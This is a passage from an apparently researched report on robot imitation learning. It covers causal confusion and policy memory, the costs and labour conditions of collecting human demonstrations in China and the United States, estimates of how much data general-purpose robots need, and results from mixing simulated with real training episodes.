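A policy can also go wrong by relying too much on its recent movements. At 50 commands a second, each action is nearly the same as the one before, so a policy with access to its own history can predict most recorded actions by continuing whatever it was doing, while making little use of what the cameras show. When it controls a robot, it may keep lifting after the object has slipped out of the gripper, or stay still because it was still a moment ago. Zeng and colleagues say this problem, known as causal confusion, is the reason most policies receive only the latest one or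 two camera frames.

The researchers wanted longer histories and had to work against this tendency. Their policy processes recent and older frames separately, and during training they hid part of the information from the recent frames 30% of the time to make it use the older ones. The amount of data also mattered. With 200 demonstrations from a program that acted on hidden plans, policies with long histories did poorly if they recomputed their actions often. With 1,000, the best long-history policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best policy limited to two frames.

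More data does not help if it repeats the same coincidence. If rubbish always goes into the bin, ten thousand more recordings would only strengthen the robot's habit of putting it there. Validation error would not reveal the problem, because the held-out recordings contain the same coincidence. Collectors have to deliberately record demonstrations that break the pattern, and testers have to ask the robot for things the demonstrators never did.

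### Reasons and alternatives

When an operator holds the gripper above a table leg for half a second, the recording shows the pause but not her reason for it. She may be checking the angle, waiting for the arm to settle, or deciding which side to approach from.

To test how much this matters, Zeng and colleagues wrote a second version of their furniture-assembly demonstrator that had a hidden plan for where to aim, waited up to 16 steps before starting the next stage, and sometimes repeated its alignment up to three times. Nothing else about the task changed. Policies trained on demonstrations from the first version did best when they chose one action at a time. Policies trained on the second version, like those trained on human demonstrations, needed to choose several actions at once and carry them out before choosing again.

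Robots that replanned too often got stuck. One would align with the table leg, back off and align again until time ran out, because two frames do not show how many alignments it has already made. In a simulated kitchen, a robot reaching for a light switch changed course and hit a knob. Each movement made sense on its own, since the demonstrator had made similar ones, but the movements belonged to different plans.

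Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of a version of DAgger in which the demonstrator takes over after a failure, adding 40 corrections each round. This fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but the loops remained because the corrections came from a demonstrator with the same hidden plans.

Policies worked better with a longer memory. With 16 to 20 frames of history, policies trained on human demonstrations of the furniture task did best when they chose new actions after every one or two steps. On a real robot, increasing the history from two frames to eight improved performance at tipping a single pill out of a bottle and at sliding a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip. But earlier frames can help a policy infer the reason for an operator's action only if they contain some trace of it. An operator who acted on hearing a latch click, for example, used information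 that no camera recorded. Written annotations can supply some of these reasons, but only those that the operator noticed and someone wrote down.

Demonstrations also leave out what would have happened if the person had acted differently. In a recording of successful work, every grip was firm enough and no glass broke, so a policy gets no indication of how close any grip came to failing. The usual training objective doesn't account for the consequences of errors either. It penalises a two-millimetre error equally in open air, where it is harmless, and at the edge of a hole, where it can jam the part. DAgger's guarantee depends on both the policy's imitation error, $\varepsilon$, and the most that a single wrong action can worsen the outcome, $u$, but training measures only $\varepsilon$.

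Demonstrations also leave out rules about what to avoid. Generalist AI argues that success in robotics includes what a robot should not do, and that this depends on the user and the workplace. If a person never puts a wet cloth on a hot stove, thousands of recordings will show cloths in other places, but a policy trained on them cannot learn whether the person avoided the stove deliberately or by chance. To learn the limits, it needs examples of attempts that crossed them, labeled with the results.

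## What demonstrations cost, and what enough of them would cost

Chinese data companies charge about 100 to 300 yuan ($14 to $43, at 7 yuan to the dollar) for an hour of recordings from wearable devices and 500 to 1,000 yuan ($71 to $143) for an hour of teleoperation, according to 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*. The article, an investigation for the business site Huxiu, also describes a garment factory that pays a seamstress 10 yuan an hour on top of her wage to wear a camera on her head.

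The seller makes much less than the difference between 10 and 100 yuan because it cannot sell every hour it pays for. 易 distinguishes between hours recorded, hours that pass a first review and hours the customer accepts. When a customer returns a batch with incomplete movements, the seller has already paid for labour, equipment and processing.

### From a paid hour to a usable one

Let $p$ be the collector's pay, $e$ the cost of equipment, and $s$ the cost of supervision and premises, all per paid hour. Only a share $r$ of the paid time goes into recording, and reviewers keep only a share $k$ of the recordings. If checking and annotation add $a$ per usable hour, a usable hour costs

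$$C = \frac{p+e+s}{r\,k} + a.$$

If an operator records for half the shift and reviewers keep two thirds of the recordings, each usable hour takes three paid hours ($rk = 1/3$). Zhao and colleagues got about the same yield with ALOHA, and Chinese employers expect slightly more. Three of the collectors in the TMTPost interviews said they normally produced three or four usable hours a day, and two of them had that as a formal target.

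The share of recordings that reviewers keep varies more widely. Customers can typically use less than 30% of crowdsourced recordings, according to *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* (高, 2026). A data company in Anhui province reached about 80% by sending its own staff to the collection sites, adding three levels of checks and attaching a history to every recording. The online retailer JD.com reports 95% for its own project, according to *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (Gasgoo, 2026). These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the customer usually decides what counts as usable.

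The table applies the formula to three cases.

| | Teleoperation, China | Teleoperation, US | Factory worker with camera, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per paid hour | $4.90 | $20 | $1.40 |
| Equipment per paid hour | $7.10 | $7.10 | $0.40 |
| Supervision and premises per paid hour | $4.90 | $20 | $1.40 |
| Usable share of paid time ($rk$) | 33% | 33% | 80% |
| Checking and annotation per usable hour | $4.90 | $20 | $4.90 |
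| Cost of a usable hour | about $55 | about $160 | about $9 |

Some of these entries are reported figures and some are assumptions. The Chinese teleoperation wage is the middle of the 5,000 to 7,000 yuan a month that the Anhui company pays its full-time collectors and annotators. The closest reported American wage is the $20 an hour advertised for a different job, operating four-legged robots on San Francisco's streets with no experience required (Compton, 2026, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*). The third wage is the garment factory's 10 yuan. 高 puts the price of a humanoid at several hundred thousand yuan and that of a good head-worn camera set at 3,000 to 8,000. The table spreads 300,000 yuan over 6,000 paid hours for the robot, and 5,000 yuan over 2,000 hours for the camera.

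The table's other inputs are guesses. It assumes that supervision and premises cost as much as the collector, and that a reviewer takes one hour to check and label each usable hour of recording. It also assumes that the factory pays its supplement only while the camera is running, and that reviewers keep 80% of what is recorded, as at the Anhui company.

Both Chinese estimates are below the reported selling prices, as expected if sellers make a profit. The American estimate is more uncertain. In 2024, Tesla offered people $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits (Rogelberg, 2024, *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits*). If that wage replaced the table's $20 throughout, a usable hour would cost about $360. Gasgoo reports only that teleoperation data often costs hundreds of dollars an hour, which is consistent with both the table's estimate and the $360 figure.

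In China the robot accounts for about 40% of the hourly cost, so a cheaper robot or a second shift would save a lot. In the United States nearly all the money is spent on people, so a company gains most from getting more recordings out of each paid hour. Recording without a robot, for example, more than doubled hourly output in the SuperSuit tests. With a worn camera, checking and annotation make up more than half the cost, so using models to write the labels would save the most. If reviewers kept only 30% of the camera recordings, the cost would rise from $9 to about $16.

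Filming the garment worker is cheap largely because the factory already pays her to sew, whereas someone who washes dishes only for the camera has to earn their whole wage from the recording. In Los Angeles, the staffing company Instawork pays about $80 for two hours of chores filmed with a head-mounted phone and wristbands, according to The Hustle's *Why do your chores for free when you could be paid*. The data company micro1 advertises similar filming at home for $8 an hour. The partner in another data company told 高 that factory workers in Africa and Latin America get $1.50.

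Sensor gloves fall between a camera and a robot in cost. In 钛媒体's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料*, from the same Chinese site as the TMTPost interviews, a reporter describes trial work in June 2026 at a Beijing company that records people wearing a camera helmet and sensor gloves. Each kit is worth about 100,000 yuan and needs two people per shift, one to wear it and one to run the software. The company said it pays a labour agency 300 yuan a day for each person, and the collector receives 200 yuan of that for a day shift. An experienced pair produces four to five usable hours of data a day, so labour costs 120 to 150 yuan per usable hour. A new pair produces two to three hours, at 200 to 300 yuan each. The reporter says robot training data generally sells for 200 to 500 yuan an hour, so at the lower end of that range a new pair would lose the company money.

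### Eight hours of towels

The Beijing job had few entry requirements, and most were physical. The interviewer asked for height and weight, and a team leader then inspected the hands of more than 40 applicants, because the gloves came in one size. On the trial day, the reporter made beds and folded towels in a rented guesthouse while wearing the helmet and three layers of gloves, with cables running to the waist. Putting the kit on and calibrating it took at least 15 minutes, so a toilet break delayed two people by almost half an hour. Equipment faults took up nearly half of the eight-hour shift.

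The company expected about 9,000 usable seconds of recording a day from a beginner and paid a bonus of 50 yuan for 18,000. Collectors had to void a recording and start again if the picture dropped out, the movements repeated earlier ones, or a face came into view.

They also had to move slowly. When the reporter folded towels at a normal pace, the team leader objected that the video blurred and the sensors would fall behind. They couldn't shake out a towel or a quilt, because their forearms had no sensors. The equipment therefore removed much of the speed that people gain by working without a robot.

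Quotas also work against variety. A company in Shanxi told its collectors to fold T-shirts, skirts and coats, in different rooms and from different angles, because near-identical recordings lose value. One of them, a student on 120 yuan a day, told TMTPost that he had to fold a garment more than a dozen times and think of a new way to do it each time. A woman in Chongqing who films her own housework and earns about 5,000 yuan a month said that a day of bed-making meant spreading a sheet 50 times. Later repetitions on the same bed probably teach a policy little more than the first few did.

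Customers have reason to be strict. The Anhui company's commercial director told 高 about a case in which collectors habitually blew on their tea before drinking. The trained robot then paused each time it handled the cup, even when the cup was empty. He considers bad data worse than missing data because a company has to clean it up before recording it again. Equipment errors can be just as expensive. Song Yu's team in Jiangsu lost several hundred hours of recordings to one wrong setting.

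Teleoperators complain of similar monotony. "The repetitiveness, it can cause some discomfort," Fernando Flores, who operates a robot to pour coffee at Encord, told the Miami Herald. Christopher (2025) reports in *AI robots' 'physical' education* that Naveen Kumar, in southern India, starts his working day by folding hand towels over and over. Many of the Shanxi student's colleagues left within two weeks, and he left after a month. High turnover also raises the cost of data, because beginners produce about half as much.

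Piece rates move part of this risk from the company to the collector. Maniformer, a subsidiary of the robot maker AgiBot, runs a platform where anyone can rent a recording device and take on tasks. Its staff had told reporters that collectors would earn 45 yuan an hour. 易 found that the basic rate was 20 yuan per approved hour and reached 45 only with the highest daily bonus. She recorded about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores. The platform approved a little over 20 minutes, and she earned less than 10 yuan. Renting the device costs 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 otherwise. At the basic rate, a collector needs almost two approved hours to cover a day's full rent.

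A piece rate makes $p$ in the formula a payment per usable hour, so the company no longer pays for breaks, faults or rejected recordings. Renting out the device turns $e$ into income. The collector bears the cost of that time and equipment instead.

### Filming homes and jobs

Many of these recordings come from private homes. The delivery company DoorDash pays couriers in some American markets to film themselves loading a dishwasher or folding clothes, and uses the footage for its own AI models and its partners', according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash's New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026). The startup Memories.ai launched a platform for similar videos in November 2026. Its customers include three frontier AI laboratories, according to Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026). KION, a Californian news station, reports that thousands of contract workers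 film for such startups.

Chinese companies reject recordings that show a face, and the Chongqing woman's employer checks whether she has appeared in her own videos. But the recordings still reveal much of the home. Fifty recordings of a bedroom show what its owner keeps there, and a company can't blur these surroundings without losing some of what it paid for, because they are part of what a policy needs to be trained on. Informed consent is also doubtful when collectors know little about the buyer. 易 writes that many of the garment workers don't know where their videos go and don't much care.

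Some collectors think about how the robots they help train will affect jobs. One of the Beijing trainees, a 36-year-old who had lost her job in IT, said as she watched another pair tidy a table that robots would do all the work in future and people would have to look for new jobs again. The Chongqing woman expects robots to need human demonstrations for some time and isn't worried. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, also says in The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that he thinks manual trades are safe for a long time.

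The threat is more direct when people record their own trade. Xinhua's *Chinese robots learn their craft from human mentors* (2026) describes a cobbler in Hebei province who wears recording equipment while he mends shoes, and a data collector in Dongguan who stocks supermarket shelves wearing a helmet camera and sensor gloves. The partner who quoted $1.50 an hour to 高 plans to sell finished skills instead of recordings. He estimates that a robot arm with a trained skill would cost $13 to $15 an hour to run, compared with about $30 for a factory worker in Europe or the United States. If he is right, the people who lose work to the robot will often live on a different continent from those who trained it, and neither group will have had much say in the change.

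### Who pays for the hours

高 cites an industry report that puts worldwide sales of this data at $242 million in 2025, nearly three times the previous year's, and forecasts $5.25 billion for 2030. 易 cites a forecast by the broker Zheshang Securities that the market for data collection will grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174 billion yuan (about $25 billion) in 2030. The second forecast for 2030 is nearly five times the first, though the two may not define the market the same way.

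Egocentric data accounts for 103 billion yuan of the higher forecast. At 200 yuan an hour, the middle of today's price range, that would buy more than 500 million hours of recordings in a single year, or more if prices fall, as the broker expects. No authoritative figures exist for current sales of egocentric data, according to 易, so the forecast has little baseline data.

Large companies and public bodies have nevertheless announced plans for big collections. JD.com plans to gather 5 million hours of human video within a year and 10 million within two, along with 1 million hours of robot data. It wants to involve up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours of video each. The state-owned operator China Mobile and the company Daimon Robotics intend to produce a million hours a year with 1,000 sets of grippers, gloves and head cameras. Each set would have to record for just under three hours every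 day. That is realistic if the equipment works better than the Beijing gloves did.

The publicly backed Beijing centre with more than 150 robots also aims for a million hours, according to Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*. If each robot yielded three usable hours a day, 250 days a year, reaching that total would take about nine years. The centre also has more than 100 devices that record demonstrations without a robot, which should shorten this.

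Private investors are interested too. Lightwheel, a Chinese company that combines simulation with robot-free recording, raised 2 billion yuan in six months. Small teams can also enter the business cheaply. The partner who spoke to 高 runs his company with a core staff of eight and says a few tens of thousands of yuan are enough to start.

Low entry costs help explain why robot makers complained to Yicai Global about uneven quality and why several have started collecting their own data.

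### A hundred thousand years of reading

How much data a general-purpose robot needs is much less certain than what an hour of it costs. The best-known figure comes from Goldberg's 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had taken almost a year to produce. At that rate, he writes, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

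The argument depends on the assumptions that an hour of reading is equivalent to an hour of robot data, that robots need about as much data as language models, that the rate of collection stays constant, and that only recordings combining video with a robot's own commands count. Goldberg doubts that simulation or internet video can fill the gap, because simulators get contact and friction slightly wrong and flat video does not show precise three-dimensional movements.

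To convert text into years, one needs the number of tokens $N$, the words per token $w$ and a reading speed $v$ in words per minute. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so reading without a break takes

$$Y = \frac{N\,w}{526{,}000\,v}\ \text{years}.$$

At 0.75 words per token and 240 words a minute, 100,000 years corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 12,000 years for the 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 2, and 1.8 million years for the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text that Potter cites. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the language model chosen for comparison. Goldberg's descriptions also differ slightly, since he counts text and images in the editorial but only text in the interview.

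The larger dispute is over how much useful data a second of robot recording contains. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay in a robotics newsletter, assumes ten useful tokens per second. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years of continuous recording to match the amount of data used to train Llama 2, or 70,000 years allowing for idle and uninformative time. With 1,000 robots, and if simulation and human video each cut the need for robot data tenfold, the essay estimates that collection would take 0.7 years and cost perhaps a billion dollars. It acknowledges that the two tenfold reductions may not multiply.

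The essay deliberately counts only ten tokens per second, although a model turns each camera image into hundreds of tokens, because successive images are nearly the same. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* makes a similar point, that 30 frames of a gripper slowly approaching a cup contain much less information than 30 tokens of text. At ten tokens per second, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens correspond to 6,300 years of continuous recording. At 200 tokens per image and ten images a second, they would correspond to only 278,000 hours, or 32 years, which is almost exactly the size of GEN-0's dataset.

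Sergey Levine prefers to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together. Wing VC quotes his estimate that those datasets were "between one and two orders of magnitude" larger than his company's robot data. If the company had the 10,000 hours used to train π0, the equivalent would be 100,000 to 1 million hours, though it may have had more by the time he spoke. Some collections have already reached that range.

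None of these conversions measures how much data a robot needs. VLAs start from models that can already recognize a sleeve, so they may need less physical data than a language model needs text. Goldberg expects them to need more, because he considers physical work more complex than language. Only experiments on robots can settle this, and published scaling laws cover too narrow a range to do so.

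### The bill

The table shows what four possible targets would cost at each of the three hourly rates, and how long each would take at the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist AI reported in November 2025.

| Target | Time at 10,000 hours a week | Worn camera ($9) | Teleoperation, China ($55) | Teleoperation, US ($160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours, the top of the range from Levine's comparison | 2 years | $9 million | $55 million | $160 million |
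| 10 million hours, a common Chinese estimate of the minimum | 19 years | $90 million | $550 million | $1.6 billion |
| 100 million hours | 190 years | $900 million | $5.5 billion | $16 billion |
| 877 million hours, or Goldberg's 100,000 years | 1,700 years | $7.9 billion | $48 billion | $140 billion |

The second target comes from the undercover report by 钛媒体. The third is a round number within Gasgoo's range for the shortfall, tens of millions to billions of hours.

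A large company could afford 100 million hours of demonstrations if most of them came from cameras worn by people. Collecting that many would take Generalist AI about 190 years at its 2025 rate, but other collectors are already much faster. Figure reports that people upload 43,200 hours a day to Index. At that rate, 100 million hours would take a little over six years, or about 21 years if only 30% of the uploads were usable.

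The cheapest column leaves out the robot data that developers usually add. According to 高, leading Chinese companies use about 80% robot-free data for pretraining and 20% robot data for adapting the model to its tasks. At the Chinese costs, 100 million hours in those proportions would cost about $1.8 billion, with 60% of the money going to robot data. Experiments such as *EgoScale* suggest that a far smaller share of robot data can be enough.

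Getting enough variety may be harder than getting enough hours. At JD.com's average of 17 hours per person, 100 million hours would need about 6 million people. A company could save on recruitment by recording fewer people for longer, but the data would be less varied. Even with varied data, the last 50 million hours would bring a smaller improvement than the first 50 million.

### "No longer limited by data"

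Generalist AI's announcement of GEN-0, three months after Goldberg's editorial, had a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years of continuous recording, compared with one year in Goldberg's calculation. It was adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of recordings every year. At the costs estimated above, collecting data at that rate would cost about $5 million a year with worn cameras and $83 million with American teleoperators. The company could also process the data fast enough, since its system could train on nearly seven years of recordings a day.

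This undermines Goldberg's assumption of a constant rate. In the interview, he says that eight hours of teleoperation give only eight hours of data, and the shifts described above give less than half that. But a company can hire thousands of people at once, and with wearable devices it doesn't have to buy a robot for each. His insistence on robot commands also looks too strict now that GEN-1 has done so well after pretraining without any robot data.

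Generalist AI's results, however, show that data still limits its robots, since GEN-0 kept improving with more of it. The company was also collecting data at an increasing rate, which would make little sense if data no longer mattered. The company's heading is more convincing if it means that a developer with enough money can now buy large amounts of physical data and predict roughly how far the prediction error will fall. That doesn't mean anyone knows how many hours of data a dependable household robot would take.

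### Robots that pay their way

To avoid paying for most of the data, Goldberg wants companies to build robots that do one job well enough for customers to pay for it, and to record everything the robots do. The income then covers the robot and its supervision, so a usable hour of data could cost nothing or even make money.

Learned policies alone are often not reliable enough to sell, so Goldberg would combine them with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide the job into modules, such as locating a parcel, planning a path and calculating joint angles, and use established geometry and physics wherever those methods work. They can test and repair each module separately, and replace it with a learned one when the learned one works better. As the robots work, they collect data that improves the learned modules and helps the company move on to a related task.

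His main example from handling objects is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded and has an interest in promoting. Its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years and collected 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per parcel. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. The company later used the data to develop robots that stack parcels, a rather different skill.

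Ambi's 22 years of data in four years works out to 5.5 years of data per year, about a tenth of Generalist AI's rate in 2025. At that pace, Ambi would need 18,000 years to close Goldberg's gap, so his remedy depends on far larger fleets. It also depends on a wider range of jobs because, as Goldberg acknowledges, most industrial robots repeat the same motions and produce little varied data. Handling even a hundred million parcels produces no data on folding shirts. A robot that folds shirts in people's homes would collect more varied data, but it has to work fairly well before anyone will pay for it. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, told Yicai Global that a robot needs to reach about 70 points out of 100 before it goes to a customer, where it can learn the rest. For now, companies have to get most of those first 70 points from demonstrations.

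## Simulation and generated data compared with demonstrations

Every demonstration takes a person's time. A physics simulator, a program that calculates how objects move when forces act on them, can produce robot episodes with very little human time. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes 630,000 simulated episodes, totaling 7,433 hours, that cost less than $0.003 each. That is about 25 cents per hour of data, compared with roughly $55 in China and $160 in the United States for an hour of usable teleoperation.

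The 25-cent figure excludes the work of building simulated kitchens and programming the robot's skills. A simulated hour is also useful only if what the policy learns from it works on a real robot. Roboticists call the drop in performance between the simulator and a real robot the sim-to-real gap.

### From an empty room to a dataset

A developer first needs scenes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, offers an open collection. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes over 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects, with 42 million stable grasps for 48,000 of the objects. People built 120 of the scenes by hand, and programs generated nearly all the others. A language model helped design 110,000 of the generated scenes, including cat cafes and museums.

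A generated room can look right and still be useless for training, so the Ai2 team runs the physics simulation for about 20 seconds to let everything settle, and removes objects that keep jittering or overlap with others. The team also tests whether loose objects can rise 5 centimetres and whether doors and lids move through their full range. The pass rate for moving parts was 99.1% in the hand-built rooms but only 65.2% in those generated by the language model.

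For simple tasks, a planner usually controls the simulated robot. This program reads the exact position of every object from the simulator, tries grasps until it finds one the arm can reach, and calculates a path without collisions. A scoring rule checks the outcome, and successful attempts go into the dataset with simulated camera images. A policy trained on this data receives the images but not the exact positions, so it learns to do the task by sight. For tasks that are hard to plan, such as handling a tool with a many-fingered hand, developers can use RL in the simulator instead.

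MimicGen, a method from 2023, starts from human demonstrations instead. A person steers the simulated robot through a task a few dozen times, and a program cuts each recording into segments that each concern one object, such as reaching for a mug. Write $O$ for the mug's pose in the recording and $G_t$ for the gripper's pose at time $t$. If the mug has the pose $O'$ in a new scene, the program sends the gripper along

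$$G'_t = O'\,O^{-1}\,G_t,$$

which keeps its path relative to the mug unchanged. The program links the segments with connecting movements, runs the result and keeps it if the task succeeds. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, used a dataset in which 50 human demonstrations of each task had become 3,000. The copies add new positions but no new methods, since all 3,000 reuse pieces of the same 50 recordings.

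Developers also vary the simulated conditions that might differ in reality, a technique known as domain randomisation. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which trained policies in the MolmoSpaces scenes, varied the lighting, the surface textures, the friction and weight of objects, the cameras and the robot's starting posture. It also disturbed the planner's movements and made the planner retry after failed grasps, which supplied examples of recovery that careful human demonstrators rarely provide. A policy that works in thousands of varied simulated rooms is more likely to work in a real one, even if none of them matches it exactly.

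### Why simulation suits walking better than handling

Simulation became the standard source of training for walking and balance long before it worked well for handling objects. A walking robot touches little except the ground, so most of what the simulator has to get right is the robot itself, and the manufacturer knows the robot's weights, lengths and motors. The policy can keep its balance largely from joint and motion sensors, so unrealistic images matter less. Engineers can also write down what they want. A simple score for each moment is

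$$r = e^{-\lVert v - v^* \rVert^2} - c\,\lVert \tau \rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the robot's velocity, $v^*$ the requested velocity, $\tau$ the torques of its motors and $c$ a small constant. The robot earns points for moving as requested and loses some for effort. RL can improve the policy through any number of simulated falls, none of which damages a robot. *SimToolReal* (2026) mentions recent work that trains walking policies for many bodies, using robots generated by a program and a shared scoring rule. A person could hardly demonstrate balance by teleoperation, since it depends on many small corrections every second.

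Nobody has an equally simple formula for a well-folded shirt, and handling depends on contact, which simulators get only approximately right. Suppose two fingers hold a cup of weight $W$ by its sides, each pressing with force $N$. Friction can carry at most $\mu N$ per finger, so the cup stays up only if

$$N \ge \frac{W}{2\mu}.$$

If the friction coefficient $\mu$ in the simulator is 0.6, a gripper needs to press a 300-gram cup with about 2.5 newtons per finger to hold it. If the real cup is wet and $\mu$ is 0.3, the gripper needs 4.9 newtons per finger, and a policy that has learned to press with 3 newtons will drop the cup. Randomising the friction in simulation can teach the policy to grip hard enough for the most slippery case, which works for a mug but may crush a paper cup.

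Soft materials are even harder to simulate, because a simulator has to calculate how a shirt stretches, folds and collides at many points. Tian and colleagues simulated 20 scanned garments, and modelled liquids as particles, but they consider tying shoelaces and threading a needle beyond current simulators. *MolmoB0T* left out soft objects. Simulators can reproduce touch at least partly. *Tacinf* (2026) trained policies on simulated touch to reproduce different grip forces when instructed. In simulation, the forces these policies predicted differed from those human teleoperators had used by at most 1.4 newtons on average, which is enough to matter when gripping an egg, though not a full milk carton.

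Simulation reduces the need for demonstrations, but programming it offsets some of the work saved. Someone has to adjust starting positions, objects and scores until the robot can learn a task, and *SimToolReal* describes this as one of the main obstacles to transfer.

### Adding simulated episodes to real ones

A developer who already has some real demonstrations can train on both kinds of data at once. If $L_{\text{sim}}$ and $L_{\text{real}}$ are the policy's errors on simulated and real episodes, training minimises

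$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{real}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of simulated examples in training. Maddukuri and colleagues tried this on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and thousands of simulated ones. Average success rose from 45.3% to 83.2%.

More than a quarter of that gain comes from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average still rises from 52% to 80%. Even simulated data made earlier for other purposes helped, raising the six-task average to 76.8%. The simulated episodes were particularly useful where the real ones had gaps. When the researchers removed every real demonstration with the cup in the middle of the table, the humanoid succeeded there in 43% of attempts. After they added simulated episodes covering the middle, it succeeded in every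 attempt.

Success depends on the mixing ratio $\alpha$ and on the camera viewpoint used in simulation. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup, an $\alpha$ of 0.99 gave 95% success, but raising it towards 0.999 lowered success to 60%. Rendering the simulated images from the wrong viewpoint reduced success from 95% to 70%.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied a single task in more depth, pushing a T-shaped block to a target. The best mixture of real and simulated data raised successes from 2 to 14 out of 20 with 10 real demonstrations, and from 10 to 19 with 50. With 150, real data alone succeeded all 20 times. In larger tests, which used a second simulator in place of the real world, adding simulated data eventually stopped improving performance, and only more data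 from the target environment raised that limit.

In those tests, policies unexpectedly got worse when the simulated images were rendered perfectly. The two environments still had different physics and so required different movements, but the policy could no longer tell from the images which one it was in. Giving it a label for the environment helped. This goes against Levine's argument that substitute data helps only where a policy cannot distinguish it from robot data, because the best policies here distinguished the two and still learned from both. The result is also a reason to work on physics before photorealism, at least for tasks like pushing.

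*InstructMove* (2026) reported a smaller gain on a harder task, in which a two-armed robot had to pick up the object named in an instruction. Policies trained on 200 real demonstrations lifted the object in 11 of 50 attempts, and adding 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised this to 18. The robot reached the right object in 34 attempts, up from 19, so many of the remaining failures occurred in the grasp itself, where contact matters most.

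RL is another way to use the simulator. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) first trains a policy on real and simulated demonstrations, then trains it with RL in simulation while continuing to train on the real demonstrations. On a drawer-opening task, this method matched or beat ordinary mixed training that used far more real demonstrations.

### Policies trained without a real robot

Ai2's *MolmoB0T* policies trained on up to 1.7 million planned episodes in simulation, without any recordings from real robots. They then picked up and placed real objects in four rooms at two institutions. The best policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts, compared with 39.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then on the teleoperated DROID recordings.

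*MolmoB0T* attributes the 40-point gap to its data, but the design of its best policy probably accounts for much of it. A second policy in the same test, also trained on the simulated data but with the same design as the older π0, succeeded in 46.5% of attempts. That is much better than π0 did with real data, so the simulated episodes were clearly valuable, but the second policy's seven-point lead over π0.5 could be chance. The simulated training also covered exactly the kind of task in the test, while π0.5 can do a wider range of tasks. On a harder task, pulling open real doors, a specialised policy grasped the handle in 4 of 9 attempts and opened the door in 2, although hardware faults interfered.

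The experiment also complicates the advice to record in as many places as possible. With 50,000 simulated picking demonstrations, adding more houses had little effect, whereas Lin and colleagues found that adding more real places helped a lot. Each simulated house contains several rooms, so even the smallest set may already have had enough variety. The policy's vision network had also learned from real images and stayed fixed during training, which may have reduced the benefit of more houses.

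For pretraining, simulated data can already replace a very large real dataset. Tian and colleagues pretrained a copy of π0 on their simulated episodes alone, then gave it and the official π0 the same further training on each task. Their copy did about 6 percentage points better on five ordinary tasks with real robots, and about as well on four difficult ones, including folding clothes and zipping a bag. The quality of the simulation mattered a great deal. In simulated tests, pretraining on an older simulated dataset, RoboCasa, gave 50% success, compared with 60% for the new data. When a real robot sorted rubbish, the success rate was 23% with RoboCasa and 90% with the new data.

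That result is also a reason for caution about judging policies inside a simulator, because a policy can become good at the simulator in ways that do not carry over to real robots. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between scores in MolmoSpaces and on real robots, but they measured it on policies that had not trained on the benchmark's data.

### How many simulated episodes replace a real one

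The number of simulated episodes needed to match a real one depends on the task. Tian and colleagues trained their model further on either simulated or real episodes and tested it on a real robot. For sorting rubbish and wiping a stain, 200 simulated episodes worked about as well as 200 real ones. For flipping a moving package and picking objects by instruction, matching 200 real episodes took about 1,600 simulated ones. At Tian and colleagues' costs, 1,600 simulated episodes come to less than $5. Two hundred teleoperated episodes would cost about $480 at the $2.42 per half-minute demonstration that *DemoFoundry* (2026) estimates.

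Other teams have made similar comparisons. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk to a table and handle objects there. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) built a simulated copy of one workspace from a short video and photographs of the objects. *DemoFoundry* used a coding agent, GPT-6 Astra, to program the robot's movements, and an image and video model to make the simulated images look real.

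| Test on a real robot | Teleoperated demonstrations per task | Success | Simulated demonstrations per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, three tasks (*Zero-HLM*) | 100 | 46.7% | 100 | 43.3% |
| Humanoid, three tasks (*Zero-HLM*) | 100 | 46.7% | 800 | 66.7% |
| Block into bowl, π0.5 (Sato and colleagues) | 100 | 86.7% | 1,000 | 93.3% |
| Two fruits onto plate, π0.5 (Sato and colleagues) | 100 | 80.0% | 1,000 | 86.7% |
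| Two fruits onto plate, SmolVLA (Sato and colleagues) | 100 | 26.7% | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Three tasks, π0.5 (*DemoFoundry*) | 50 | 62.2% | 100 | 77.8% |

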